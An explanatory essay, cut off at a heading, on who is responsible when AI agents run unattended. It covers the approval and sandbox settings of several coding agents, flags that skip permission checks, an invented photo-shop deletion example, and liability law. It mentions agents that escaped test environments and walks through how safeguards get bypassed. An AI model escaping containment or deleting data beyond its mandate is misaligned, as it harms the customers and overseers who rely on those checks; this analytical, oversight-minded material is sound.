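# Who Is Responsible When AI Agents Run With No Human to Ask

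## When an agent needs approval and nobody is there

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it run commands, send messages or delete files. Many agent products can pause before a risky action and ask a person to allow or refuse it. This approval prompt works only if somebody is watching, and often nobody is, because agents now run on nightly schedules, inside the automated pipelines that test and publish software, or in the background while their owners do other work. An unattended run is one in which nobody is available to answer the agent's questions. Software manuals usually call this headless or non-interactive mode.

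When such a run does damage, several parties may be responsible. The operator is the person or organisation that started the agent and chose its task, access and settings. The developer trained the underlying model, and the vendor sells the product built on it. These two, sometimes the same company, are together called the makers. A contract or statute may already assign the loss to someone, and in some cases perhaps nobody meets the ordinary conditions for blame. Much depends on what happened to the request for approval, which is largely determined by the product's design and settings.

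### How an action comes to need approval

A model cannot delete a file by itself. It produces a short structured message, called a tool call, that names a tool and its inputs, such as a deletion command and a folder. The vendor's software reads the message and either carries out the command or does not. It then returns the result to the model, which proposes the next step.

Permission settings determine whether the software allows an action the agent proposes, refuses it or refers it to a person. The operator or the vendor sets these rules before the run. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, applies them in a fixed order. It first blocks any action that matches a deny rule. It then checks the permission mode, a baseline for the whole session that may approve the action, and after that the allow rules. If the action is still undecided, Claude Code sends the decision to a person or to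 a program the operator has written to answer instead.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control in its rival product, Codex. The operating system enforces a sandbox that limits what the agent can access, and an approval policy determines when the agent must stop and ask. In the usual interactive set-up, Codex edits files in its working folder freely but asks before editing anything outside it or using the network.

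"Ask" therefore mostly holds the actions that nobody ruled out or approved in advance. The sorting can also go wrong. *Hook ASK output not stopping agent*, one user's bug report about the coding tool Cursor, describes a January 2026 version that ran a file deletion command even though a checking program the user had attached returned "ask". According to the report, Cursor did block the command when the program returned "deny".

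### The photo-printing shop

An invented example will help compare the possibilities. A photo-printing shop keeps its customers' albums in rented online storage, and every night an agent deletes duplicates and abandoned uploads. The agent can make small deletions on its own, but a person must approve large ones. It requests a large deletion about ten times a year, and one in a thousand of these requests is wrong because it lists albums that customers still want. Carrying out a wrong request destroys the albums of 4,000 customers, a loss of 600,000 euros at 150 euros per customer.

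Ten requests a year, with one in a thousand wrong, means one wrong request per century on average, or a chance of about 1 per cent in any given year. If every request went through, the average loss would be 6,000 euros a year, but in any one year the shop would lose either nothing or far more than that. An owner who ran the shop for forty years would probably never see a wrong request. A vendor with a thousand such shops as clients should expect about ten every year.

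Four parties are involved. The shop is the operator. A vendor sold it the clean-up agent, and a separate developer trained the agent's underlying model. The customers own the photographs, but they did not choose the agent and know nothing about its settings.

### What happens to the request at three in the morning

Most current products refuse by default when an agent makes a request that needs approval and nobody is there to give it. According to Anthropic's manual for Claude Code, as it stood in November 2026, runs started by a script begin in Manual mode, and the software denies any call that needs approval unless the operator has arranged for something to approve it. The model receives the denial and continues with whatever else it can do. For scheduled jobs, Anthropic advises adding the setting `--permission-prompts none`, which also tells the model that nobody can approve the request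 and that it should not try again.

Amazon's coding agent Kiro returns an error when a tool call needs approval and nobody is there to give it. Kiro's manual page *Headless mode*, which Amazon updated on 26 November 2026, includes the error message for a call by a sub-agent, a helper that the main agent starts. The message contains a notice that non-interactive mode does not support approval, followed by the instruction "Use --trust-all-tools to auto-approve." An operator who does this approves every tool call in the run, although the same page recommends listing only the tools that the job needs.

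The evidence for Cursor is a forum thread, *Disable permissions ask in sandbox*, in which Hedi_Ghediri asked for a way to make unapproved commands simply fail. According to the reply, headless mode already does this: unless the operator adds `--force`, Cursor silently denies any command not on its allow list, and the agent reacts to the failure as best it can.

Codex does something similar with its sandbox. By default, a scripted run can read files but can't change anything unless the operator widens its access, according to OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode*. The Chinese edition of that manual page, *非交互模式*, still gave the same default in September 2026. Scheduled runs in the Codex app follow the user's sandbox settings and use an approval policy called "never" where the organisation permits it. Under that policy, Codex doesn't ask for approval, and a call that needs more than the sandbox allows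 fails, according to OpenAI's *Automations*.

Refusing large deletions saves the albums, but it also blocks the other 999 in every thousand, which are all harmless. The shop's storage bill then grows until somebody reads the log, the time-ordered record of what the agent did, and notices why.

Continue, another coding agent, removes tools before the run begins. In headless mode it excludes every tool that would normally prompt for approval because, according to Continue's *Headless Mode*, "there's no one to approve them". The operator can restore a tool by naming it after `--allow`. At the shop, this would block more than refusal would. If the deletion tool as a whole were set to "ask", the agent could not make the small deletions either. The model would also never propose the large one, so the log would contain no refusal for anyone to notice.

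An approval request can also stall a run. The desktop version of Claude Code can start scheduled tasks on the user's machine, and according to Anthropic, a run that meets an approval prompt waits until someone finds the session and answers. The app skips a scheduled run while the previous one is still in progress, so the shop could miss several nights of cleaning because of one unanswered prompt. To avoid stalls, Anthropic suggests running the task once by hand and choosing "always allow" at each prompt. The person setting up the task then approves deletions in advance, when nobody can know which files the agent will list.

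Claude Code puts a time limit on the wait in one case, when the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory. A terminal session then shows a two-minute countdown, even in modes that otherwise skip prompts. If nobody presses a key, the software denies the command. After three unanswered countdowns, it denies such commands immediately, without a countdown.

The fourth design approves everything automatically. Most of the products have a setting for this, such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code, `danger-full-access` in Codex and `--trust-all-tools` in Kiro. Anthropic tells users to reserve its version for isolated environments because it offers no protection against unintended actions. Deny rules still apply, so the operator can forbid particular commands. Scheduled tasks on Anthropic's own servers also run without approval prompts, according to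 the company's April 2026 description. If the shop has chosen full approval and no deny rule covers the deletion, the agent deletes the albums overnight.

Finally, something else, such as an ordinary program, can decide in the person's place. By default, Qoder, another coding agent, denies any action that needs confirmation, but when another application controls Qoder, it forwards the question to that application. The shop could write a program that refuses any deletion affecting an album that a customer has opened in the past year. Claude Code has the same arrangement, but a run waits for the program's answer unless the operator has turned prompts off.

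In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews most actions that the rules have not settled. Its default block list includes mass deletion on cloud storage, which the shop's agent has proposed. The operator can lift a block, but only by naming both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. The classifier also blocks actions that the operator's instructions prohibit, but Anthropic warns that a prohibition can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for anything that must hold. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the person. A scripted run with nobody to ask skips the action and continues.

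OpenAI offers a reviewer agent for Codex on similar lines, and if the reviewer times out the action does not run. There is a trap for scheduled jobs, however. The reviewer works only where approvals are interactive, and under the policy "never" there is nothing for it to review, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. "Never" is the policy that Codex's scheduled runs adopt wherever the organisation allows it. An operator could turn the reviewer on, schedule the job and have no reviewer. (How well programs and second models judge, compared with a person, is a separate matter.)

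Vendors can change these defaults from one version to the next. Until version 2.1.302, some scripted runs of Claude Code could begin in auto mode instead of Manual. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an independent blog post, lists several changes to Codex in the summer of 2026. Version 0.149.0, released on 20 August, retired an approval policy that prompted before every command that changed anything. The suggested replacement prompts only when the agent tries to leave its sandbox. Until version 0.150.0, according to the same post, the sandbox on Linux and Windows let the agent reach file locations that the software could not check against its rules. A business that set up a job in spring and has installed updates since may therefore be running it under different rules by December because the vendor changed them. Kiro has a different problem. If it cannot start a sandbox that the settings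 request, it prints a warning and continues, even when nobody is there to read it, unless the operator has added a flag that makes the run stop.

### Why operators switch the prompts off

Two projects have published their reasoning. Claude Ops is a monitoring agent that runs Claude Code on a schedule inside a container, a sealed-off software environment. Its decision record, *ADR-0028*, starts from the premise that the agent would otherwise hang forever at its first tool call. It compares four remedies: the flag that skips permissions, automatically answering "yes" to each prompt, a wrapper program that could answer and log every approval, and a rebuild on Anthropic's programming kit. The project chose the flag, largely because it needed no new code.

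The record's safety case is that the flag removes the prompt but the list of allowed tools still rejects everything not on it. According to Anthropic's current manual, however, allow rules have no effect in that mode, and only deny rules still block tools. The premise is also outdated, since scripted runs now deny by default, whereas Claude Ops expected them to hang. The record may have been accurate for an older version, and it requires a check after every upgrade. But the suggested check is to try a blocked tool and confirm that it is rejected, and a deny rule would make that check pass even if the allow list no longer restricted anything.

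A project on Stanford University's code server runs four looping agents, one of which fixes problems in the code while the others review, merge and report. At first, each agent had a list of permitted commands, and the software refused everything else. An agent that met a refusal was instructed to set the item aside and exit. The project changed this policy because, according to xuwang in *feat(agentic): run loop workers under bypass + per-role deny guardrails*, such a list "can only ever DENY" when no human is present, and it stalls the agent as soon as it needs a command that nobody thought to include. All four agents now skip the approval prompts, and a short deny list is the main restraint. The fixing agent may not overwrite shared history or change where the code goes. The other three may not publish changes or use the editing tools.

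xuwang tested that a deny rule still holds in this mode, and is candid about the limits. The three agents that are meant only to read could still alter files through ordinary shell commands, since no list can name every command that changes something. The author considers this harmless because they work on throwaway copies. A faulty settings file is a worse problem: in headless mode the software silently ignores it, and the deny list disappears with it. The record of the change names a model, Claude Opus 4.8, as co-author, so an AI system had a hand in writing the rules for unattended AI systems.

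Both projects ended up skipping the approval prompts, and the photo shop would face the same pressure as the Stanford project. Every refusal stalls work, and the operator can see the delay. Approving everything does no harm for years, and when harm does come, it reaches the customers first. The shop also lacks the Stanford project's excuse, because its agent works on the only copies of the albums.

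### Four meanings of responsibility

Now suppose the shop had skipped the prompts and the albums were gone. "Who was responsible?" can mean at least four things, and the responsible party may differ between them.

One kind of responsibility is the duty to prevent harm, which exists before anything goes wrong and which several parties can hold at once. The shop decides whether large deletions run without a check and whether there is a backup. The vendor decides what the product does when nobody answers. The developer influences how often the model proposes a wrong deletion. None of them can fulfill the duty just by pointing out that the others have it too.

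Answerability is the duty to explain what happened, and justify it, to those entitled to ask. The shop owes its 4,000 customers an explanation even if it acted sensibly throughout. It may need the vendor's help to give one, for instance if only the vendor can say why the software treated a setting as it did.

Blame is a judgement that someone fell short of what others could fairly expect and deserves criticism for it. People are normally to blame only if they knew or should have known of the danger and could have acted otherwise. An employee who typed the skip-permissions flag because an error message recommended it is less clearly to blame than one who had read the warnings and ignored them.

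Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to accept a penalty. Under negligence law, a party is liable if it fails to take reasonable care, so liability stays fairly close to blame. Under strict liability, a party must pay even without proof that it was careless. An insurer may also pay the whole 600,000 euros, though nobody would say it was to blame. Conversely, a vendor may deserve criticism for a poor default but owe nothing because the contract excludes the claim.

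Claude Code does not distinguish between these meanings when an operator turns off permission prompts. The first time someone starts an interactive session in skip-permissions mode, the software shows a warning and asks them to accept responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. The wording does not make clear whether this means a duty to take precautions, a duty to explain, or a promise to bear the loss, and the shop's customers are not party to it in any case. The warning does not appear in non-interactive mode. A background session requires a recorded acceptance, but this is a line in a settings file that an organisation can set centrally for its staff, so the employee who schedules the nightly clean-up may never have been asked to accept responsibility.

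## The view that the operator answers

A warning like Claude Code's makes sense if the person who starts an agent is responsible for whatever it does. The argument is that software cannot owe duties to anyone, so any duty connected with an agent's work must fall on a person or a company. On this view, the operator is responsible because they chose the task and the agent's access, decided to run it with no human to ask, and used the permission settings to approve its actions in bulk beforehand.

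Courts and lawmakers largely accept the claim about software. The claims about choice and approval are true of only some unattended runs. Even when all three claims are true, the conclusion that the operator is responsible needs a limit.

### Whose act is it?

An agent owns nothing and no court can order it to pay, so lawmakers have started from the rule that its acts are legally someone else's. The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted in 2024, is a template that countries can enact as their own law. It covers computer systems that make or perform contracts without needing a person to review each action. Under article 7, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. Otherwise, it counts as the act of the person who used the system to carry it out. An unexpected outcome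 does not by itself change this.

In its guide to the Model Law, UNCITRAL describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. Who deployed the system, who controlled its operation, who benefited, the type of contract and trade custom may all help a court identify the user. The user need not have known about the individual step. If the photo shop's agent ordered ten times the usual storage overnight, the order would be attributed to the shop.

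However, attribution is only a first step towards liability, which the Model Law leaves to other rules. It also leaves open any claim the user may have against the system's supplier. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this. For example, a storage company could not simply charge for an order of a million times the usual space.

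American law reached a similar position earlier. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, allows two programs to form a contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing.

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, which makes them hard to apply when programs made the deal. Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in Quoine v B2C2 (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through software. In 2017 a technical failure on Quoine's side disrupted its prices, and B2C2's program sold one currency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. The programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the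 same output, so the court looked at what B2C2's programmer knew from when he wrote the program up to the trades. The majority found that he had not known of any such mistake, and Quoine lost.

That approach is harder to apply to an AI agent. It can produce different outputs from the same input, and the people who trained the model have probably never heard of the photo shop. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would let courts in such cases infer a person's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which it began operating, but dropped the idea and left the matter to judges.

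In Moffatt v Air Canada (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), a bill analysis, recounts the case from a BBC report. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, but the airline then refused the discount. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's defence and awarded Moffatt $812.02 in damages and fees. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

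The Moffatt ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. It also concerns statements that a customer relied on. The law firm Slaughter and May explains in a summary of English law that a business that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will probably be responsible for what the chatbot tells people. The photo shop's agent told the customers nothing. The customers could cite Moffatt against the excuse that the agent was a separate party, but they would still need another reason why the shop must pay for the deletion.

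### California's ban on one excuse

California has barred the kind of argument the airline made. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 316 in October 2025 (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). Under the law, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

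Technet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared courts would read it as a ban on any evidence about how the AI behaved, including evidence that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was at fault. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316*. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people or companies.

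The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that claimants must still prove every element of their case, such as carelessness and causation. The law rules out the autonomy defence, but the committee knew of no defendant who had won with it.

If the photo shop were in California, it could not defend itself by saying that the agent had decided on its own to delete the albums. It could still try to show that no careful shop would have expected such a mistake, or that the vendor's software had failed to apply a rule against it. The vendor and the developer could not use the defense that the agent acted on its own either, since the law covers all three and does not rank them.

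Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also regards agents as tools. Zweifel-Keegan's opinion column *A view from DC* (2026) quotes his remarks at a Reuters event on 25 September. Ferguson said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" According to the column, he also criticised the use of human terms for agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

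Ferguson's example is easy because the tool does what its user told it to do. The photo shop's case is harder, because the shop never told its agent to delete albums that customers wanted. Ferguson's record hints at how he would divide responsibility in a case like that. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He objected to punishing a developer for a general-purpose product that other people might misuse, and the FTC later cancelled the order under his chairmanship. This suggests he would hold the user responsible. But by autumn 2026 the FTC was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, partly over agents that had got out of their test environments. The company that built the model often also runs it in such tests, so the investigation does not show how Ferguson would divide responsibility between maker and operator.

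### Did the operator choose, and did it approve?

The operator usually chooses the agent's task and access. The photo shop decided to let an agent delete files, and it could have rented storage that keeps deleted files recoverable for a month. It didn't need to know how the model works to make either decision.

It is less clear whether the operator chose to have no person present. An owner who schedules a job for three in the morning and adds a flag to skip permissions has chosen to have no check. An owner who turned on Codex's reviewer agent, then lost it by scheduling the job, has not knowingly made that choice. Nor has a business whose vendor changed the defaults in an update. Under negligence law, the test in such cases is what the operator should have known. A careful operator could have learned about the Codex restriction from OpenAI's manual, but could not have discovered an undocumented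 fault by reading.

Describing a permission rule as approval in bulk can also mislead, because the rule covers actions that nobody has proposed yet. At the shop, an approval prompt would show a particular list of albums, and the owner could open a few of them before answering. An owner who allows all deletions has accepted the risk that some will be wrong, but hasn't approved any particular deletion. The owner has still made a decision and can fairly be asked to defend it.

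The shop would find it hard to defend letting every request through, which costs an average of 6,000 euros a year in lost albums. If the software instead held large deletions until morning and an employee spent half an hour checking each one, ten requests a year would take five hours and cost 200 euros at 40 euros an hour. The check would pay for itself if it caught one in every thirty wrong requests.

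An operator can also use settings to refuse an action in advance, by writing a deny rule. If the software carries out the action anyway, the argument from early approval favours the operator, who did not approve it. This can happen if the settings file is faulty, as the Stanford project warned. The operator may still be responsible, because a test run might have caught the fault.

### What English law would require

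The *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* gives the fullest recent account of how ordinary law applies to these cases. It covers harm that nobody intended. Lavy, Munden and colleagues, a team of barristers, drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body with government backing, chaired by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos. The taskforce published it on 7 July 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). It does not bind the courts, though Mishcon de Reya predicts in *AI and liability* (2026) that judges will find it persuasive.

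Under the English rule of vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The taskforce concluded that the rule cannot apply to an AI's acts, because only a legal person can commit the original wrong. If a night clerk had carelessly deleted the albums, the customers could have claimed against the shop for the clerk's carelessness alone. When an agent deletes them, the customers must identify a careless person or company. This is a difficulty for the operator view, because the premise that software cannot owe duties removes the simplest claim against the operator. The customers can still make that claim if an employee set up the agent carelessly, since the shop is vicariously liable for that employee.

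If no contract settles who is liable, the usual claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell below the required standard, and that this caused a foreseeable kind of loss. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that a careless user of AI and the developer of a narrowly targeted application are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but that the developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable if the use was unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Whittaker belonged to the expert group that advised the drafters.

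Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) says that a court deciding whether a user was careless would look at which AI the user chose, how it was tested and whether using AI was reasonable at all. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce thought professionals such as lawyers and doctors would likely be negligent if they failed to oversee the AI's output. A court could ask similar questions about a photo shop's deletion agent that nobody supervised, even though running a photo shop is not a profession with its own code of practice.

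Some defendants owe what lawyers call a non-delegable duty, which means they remain liable even if they hand the work to someone else. The taskforce's example is a hospital trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the trust may be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution, and it would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. This is the strongest form of the operator view, but such duties are rare (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026). They may arise for hospitals, schools, prisons and care homes, and employers owe one to their staff, but a shop that stores photographs probably doesn't have one.

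#### Proving the cause

The customers must also prove that the shop's carelessness caused their loss, which ordinarily means showing that the loss would not have happened without the careless act. If they argue that somebody should have been awake to read the request, they must show that this person would probably have noticed the mistake. They do not need such evidence if they argue that the shop should never have switched off the default refusal, because the software would have stopped the deletion by itself.

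The taskforce added a discussion of a looser test, material contribution to damage, for harm with several wrongdoers. In its example, two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river. The two releases together push the pollution over a threshold that neither would have crossed alone, and a court could hold each plant liable for contributing. Cases like the albums would seldom need the looser test. The shop's setting and the agent's error both pass the ordinary one, because the software would have refused the deletion without the setting, and there would have been nothing harmful to refuse without the error.

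Missing evidence is a more likely obstacle. If the defendant should have kept records and did not, a court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically, as in Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company (2010). The taskforce suggested that this could apply where an AI developer failed to record inputs it should have recorded. In Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), where scientists could not establish the cause of an illness, the court accepted proof that the defendant had materially increased the risk. Courts have not extended that exception beyond personal injury, so it would probably not help people who had lost photographs. According to the Law Gazette, the drafters warned that "liability gaps" might still emerge where claimants cannot prove causation.

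#### When the agent's own decision comes in between

A defendant sometimes escapes liability because someone else's independent decision came between the careless act and the harm. A knife manufacturer knows that criminals misuse knives, but a criminal's choice to stab someone usually breaks the chain of causation. An operator might argue that the agent's choice to delete the albums breaks the chain too.

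The taskforce thought this unlikely to work. It compared an autonomous AI to a child, whose acts usually do not break the chain even when they are deliberate. Its conclusion, which Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes, is that a developer, a deployer or both would very likely be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". (A deployer is what this account calls an operator.)

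The outcome then depends on how broadly a court describes the kind of act. Hardly anyone could foresee that an agent would destroy 4,000 customers' albums on a particular night because it misread their dates, but anyone who gives an agent the power to delete files can foresee that it may delete the wrong ones. Nearly all operators would have an excuse under the narrower description, and few would under the broader one. The taskforce's wording favours the broader description because it refers to acts of a kind, but the judge still decides how specific the description should be.

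The conclusion also supports the operator view only in part, because it names the developer as well as the deployer. Pinsent Masons conclude that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. A&O Shearman report the opposing concern that, at higher levels of autonomy, courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops further. If nobody was careless, and no contract or rule of strict liability applies, the person who suffered the loss bears it.

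### Two objections

Operators cannot inspect the models they use. The photo shop cannot find out why the agent lists one album and not another, and would not understand the explanation. The shop also learns little from experience. After ten years and a hundred large deletions without a mistake, it could only be reasonably confident that the error rate is below about 3 per cent, which is thirty times the true rate. A vendor with a thousand such shops sees a hundred requests in about four days. It seems unfair to make the party with the least information answer for the model's mistakes.

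Supporters of the operator view can reply that the shop does not need to understand the model to limit the damage. It can keep a backup or deny large deletions, just as employers lock the safe without knowing what their staff are thinking. This reply is convincing for mistakes that ordinary precautions would contain, but not for faults that defeat the precautions themselves, such as software that ignores a deny rule. According to Mandagere, a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict, and a shopkeeper should not be expected to foresee more than a programmer.

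The other objection is that small firms cannot pay. A judgment for 600,000 euros could bankrupt the photo shop, and its customers would then recover only part of their money. The shop may also be unable to recover the money from its suppliers. A&O Shearman describes businesses between the customers and the big developers as a "squeezed middle", liable to their customers but without matching protection in their contracts with suppliers.

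A supporter of the view might answer that poverty has never been a defence to negligence, and that a firm which can't afford its mistakes should buy insurance or use a less dangerous agent. That is right about who should pay, but it doesn't help customers whose claim is against a firm with no money. The vendor is also better placed to spread the cost. Across a thousand shops the expected loss is 6 million euros a year, which the vendor could recover by charging each shop 6,000 euros. If the shops always paid, the vendor would have less reason to spend money on reducing the error rate. These are reasons to involve other parties as well, but the shop still has its own duty to take care.

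### How the view applies to the photo shop

Suppose again that the shop skipped the prompts, wrote no deny rule and kept no backup, and that the agent deleted the albums. The operator view gives the right result here. The shop removed a built-in protection from the only copies of other people's photographs when an easy precaution was available. It had a duty to prevent the loss and is to blame for failing. If English law applied, a negligence claim would have a good chance of success, and the customers might not need one if their contracts promised safe storage. The shop might argue that the customers should have kept their own copies. English courts can reduce damages when a claimant was partly at fault, but never to nothing, and people who trusted a shop to keep their albums do not seem very careless.

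Much of this could change if the shop had set a rule against large deletions, tested it and followed the vendor's announcements, and an unannounced fault in an update had then disabled the rule. The action might still legally count as the shop's, because the shop used the agent. It would be hard to call the shop careless, though a court might still ask why it had no backup. A claim against the vendor would look stronger, whether for negligence or, where the law allows it, for a defective product.

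## The view that the makers answer

If a vendor's faulty update disables a shop's rule against large deletions, few people would expect the shop to pay for the resulting damage. Supporters of the makers view go further and argue that the developer and the vendor should usually answer for what an agent does unattended, even when the operator was also careless, because the makers can prevent more of the harm at a lower cost.

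### What the makers control

An operator who never changes the settings gets the vendor's default for what happens when nobody answers a request. The vendor also influences operators who do change the settings. For example, Kiro's error message recommends full approval.

The makers also see far more of an agent's mistakes than any one shop does, and if the vendor finds the cause, it can correct every copy with one update. Suppose a vendor supplies a thousand shops, and a correction that halves the agent's error rate costs 500,000 euros. The correction would save customers 3 million euros a year across all the shops, but only 3,000 at any one of them. No single shop would pay for the correction, and none could make it themselves.

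The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Only the makers can lower the error rate, but the shop may be able to keep a backup more cheaply. Calabresi's principle therefore supports holding the makers responsible for some safeguards and the operator responsible for others.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, adds that the people harmed cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. It also argues that developers use contracts to pass liability to smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the model. The institute compares frontier AI development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals, for which American courts have often imposed strict liability. That comparison fits catastrophic risks better than it fits a clean-up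 job at a photo shop.

The case for holding the makers responsible is even stronger when nobody approves the agent's actions. A person who approves each step can stop a harmful one. Without that check, the outcome depends more on how the makers trained the model and built the product around it. This is one reason to accept the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable when its system can do more on its own.

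But greater autonomy adds to the makers' responsibility without removing the operator's. The makers built an agent that can work alone, and the operator chose to leave it alone with the only copies of the albums. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce thought that much would also depend on how closely someone supervised the system or should have.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

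European Union law puts much of the view that makers are responsible into practice. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer must compensate people harmed by a defective product even if nobody proves that the manufacturer was careless. The directive replaces rules from 1985 that left unclear whether software was a product.

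Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It applies to products that reach the market after that date, so an agent that went on sale in spring 2026 stays under the 1985 rules unless a later update changes it so much that the law treats it as a new product. If a state misses the deadline, customers there cannot use the directive directly against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible.

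#### Who is the manufacturer?

The directive now treats software as a product however the buyer gets it, including through an online subscription. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a vendor that builds such software into a paid product is liable for defects in that software.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops or produces a product, has somebody else design or make it, or sells it under their own name. The vendor of the photo shop's agent clearly qualifies. The model's developer is also liable if the model is a defective component that made the agent defective, and the customers could then claim the full sum from either company. The developer has a defence if the fault lies in the vendor's design. It could argue that every model makes mistakes and that the vendor should not have let this one delete albums unchecked. If the manufacturer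 is outside the EU, the customers can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

The shop is normally not a manufacturer, so its customers would have to sue it under ordinary national law, which the directive leaves in place. But a shop that built its own agent could be a manufacturer, because the definition includes businesses that make a product for their own use.

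A shop that substantially modified the vendor's agent might also count as a maker. Where no specific safety rule sets the threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also increases or alters the danger. Using a flag that skips permissions is unlikely to meet this test, since the vendor supplied the flag and can hardly say it did not foresee its use.

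#### What counts as a defect?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts look at all the circumstances, including the product's design, its instructions, its foreseeable use and any ability it has to learn after sale. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

The faulty update is an easy case, because people can expect a rule against large deletions to keep working. The skip-permissions flag is harder, because the vendor would reply that its agent refused by default, that the manual warned against the flag and that everyone knows AI makes mistakes.

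The directive's preamble, which guides judges in interpreting it, weakens the vendor's reply. It states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and that foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable, such as mistakes by a user who has stopped concentrating. It also states that manufacturers who design a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

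Even so, not every error is a defect. An agent that gets one in a thousand large deletions wrong may be as safe as people expect if the shop can restore the files, but the same error rate looks much worse if the files are gone for good.

#### Which losses can the customers recover?

The directive covers destroyed data for the first time, but only for individuals who do not use the data professionally. The shop therefore has no claim, and neither does a customer who works part-time as a wedding photographer and keeps portfolio pictures in an album. The directive covers more physical property, excluding only things used exclusively for work. If a defective heater burned prints that the photographer used as a portfolio and also displayed in the family home, the manufacturer would have to pay.

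The vendor might argue that the exclusion applies to everyone because the shop's business is storing albums, so it used them all professionally. That reading would leave most people without a claim for private files lost in commercial storage, which is hard to reconcile with the directive's aim of protecting individuals.

The sum is also uncertain. The example assumes a loss of 150 euros per customer, which could include the cost of recovering or recreating pictures. But much of the real loss may be sentimental, and the directive covers such losses only where national law allows compensation for them. If customers can retrieve their albums from a backup for free, they may have no material loss to claim.

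#### The manufacturer's defences

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence is narrow for software, because the manufacturer remains liable for defects in updates it controls and for failing to supply updates the product needs to stay safe. The vendor could not avoid paying for its faulty update by showing that the agent worked properly when the shop bought it.

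Another defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product. Even if the vendor couldn't have predicted which files an agent would delete, the defence would probably not help, because the software industry already knows that agents sometimes delete the wrong ones.

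The vendor cannot use the shop's carelessness as a defence against the shop's customers. A court can reduce compensation because the injured person was at fault, but not because a third party, such as the shop, was. If the agent was defective, the vendor would owe the customers the full amount even if the shop had ignored every warning. It could then try to recover part of the money from the shop under national law. It could not exclude the customers' claims by contract. The customers would still have to prove the defect, although courts can sometimes presume one.

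### American product liability

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Claims about agents would usually concern the design or the warnings. Errors in manufacturing a single copy rarely matter for software, since the copies are identical.

Many states require someone who claims a product's design is defective to show that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. Other states judge the design wholly or partly by whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. A failure-to-warn claim concerns foreseeable dangers that were not obvious to the user and that the maker should have explained.

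The photo shop's customers would have more trouble with the second kind of claim if the manual clearly said to use the skip-permissions flag only in isolated environments. They could reply that the warning never reached the person who needed it. An error message that recommends full approval without mentioning the danger would strengthen their case.

#### Is software a product?

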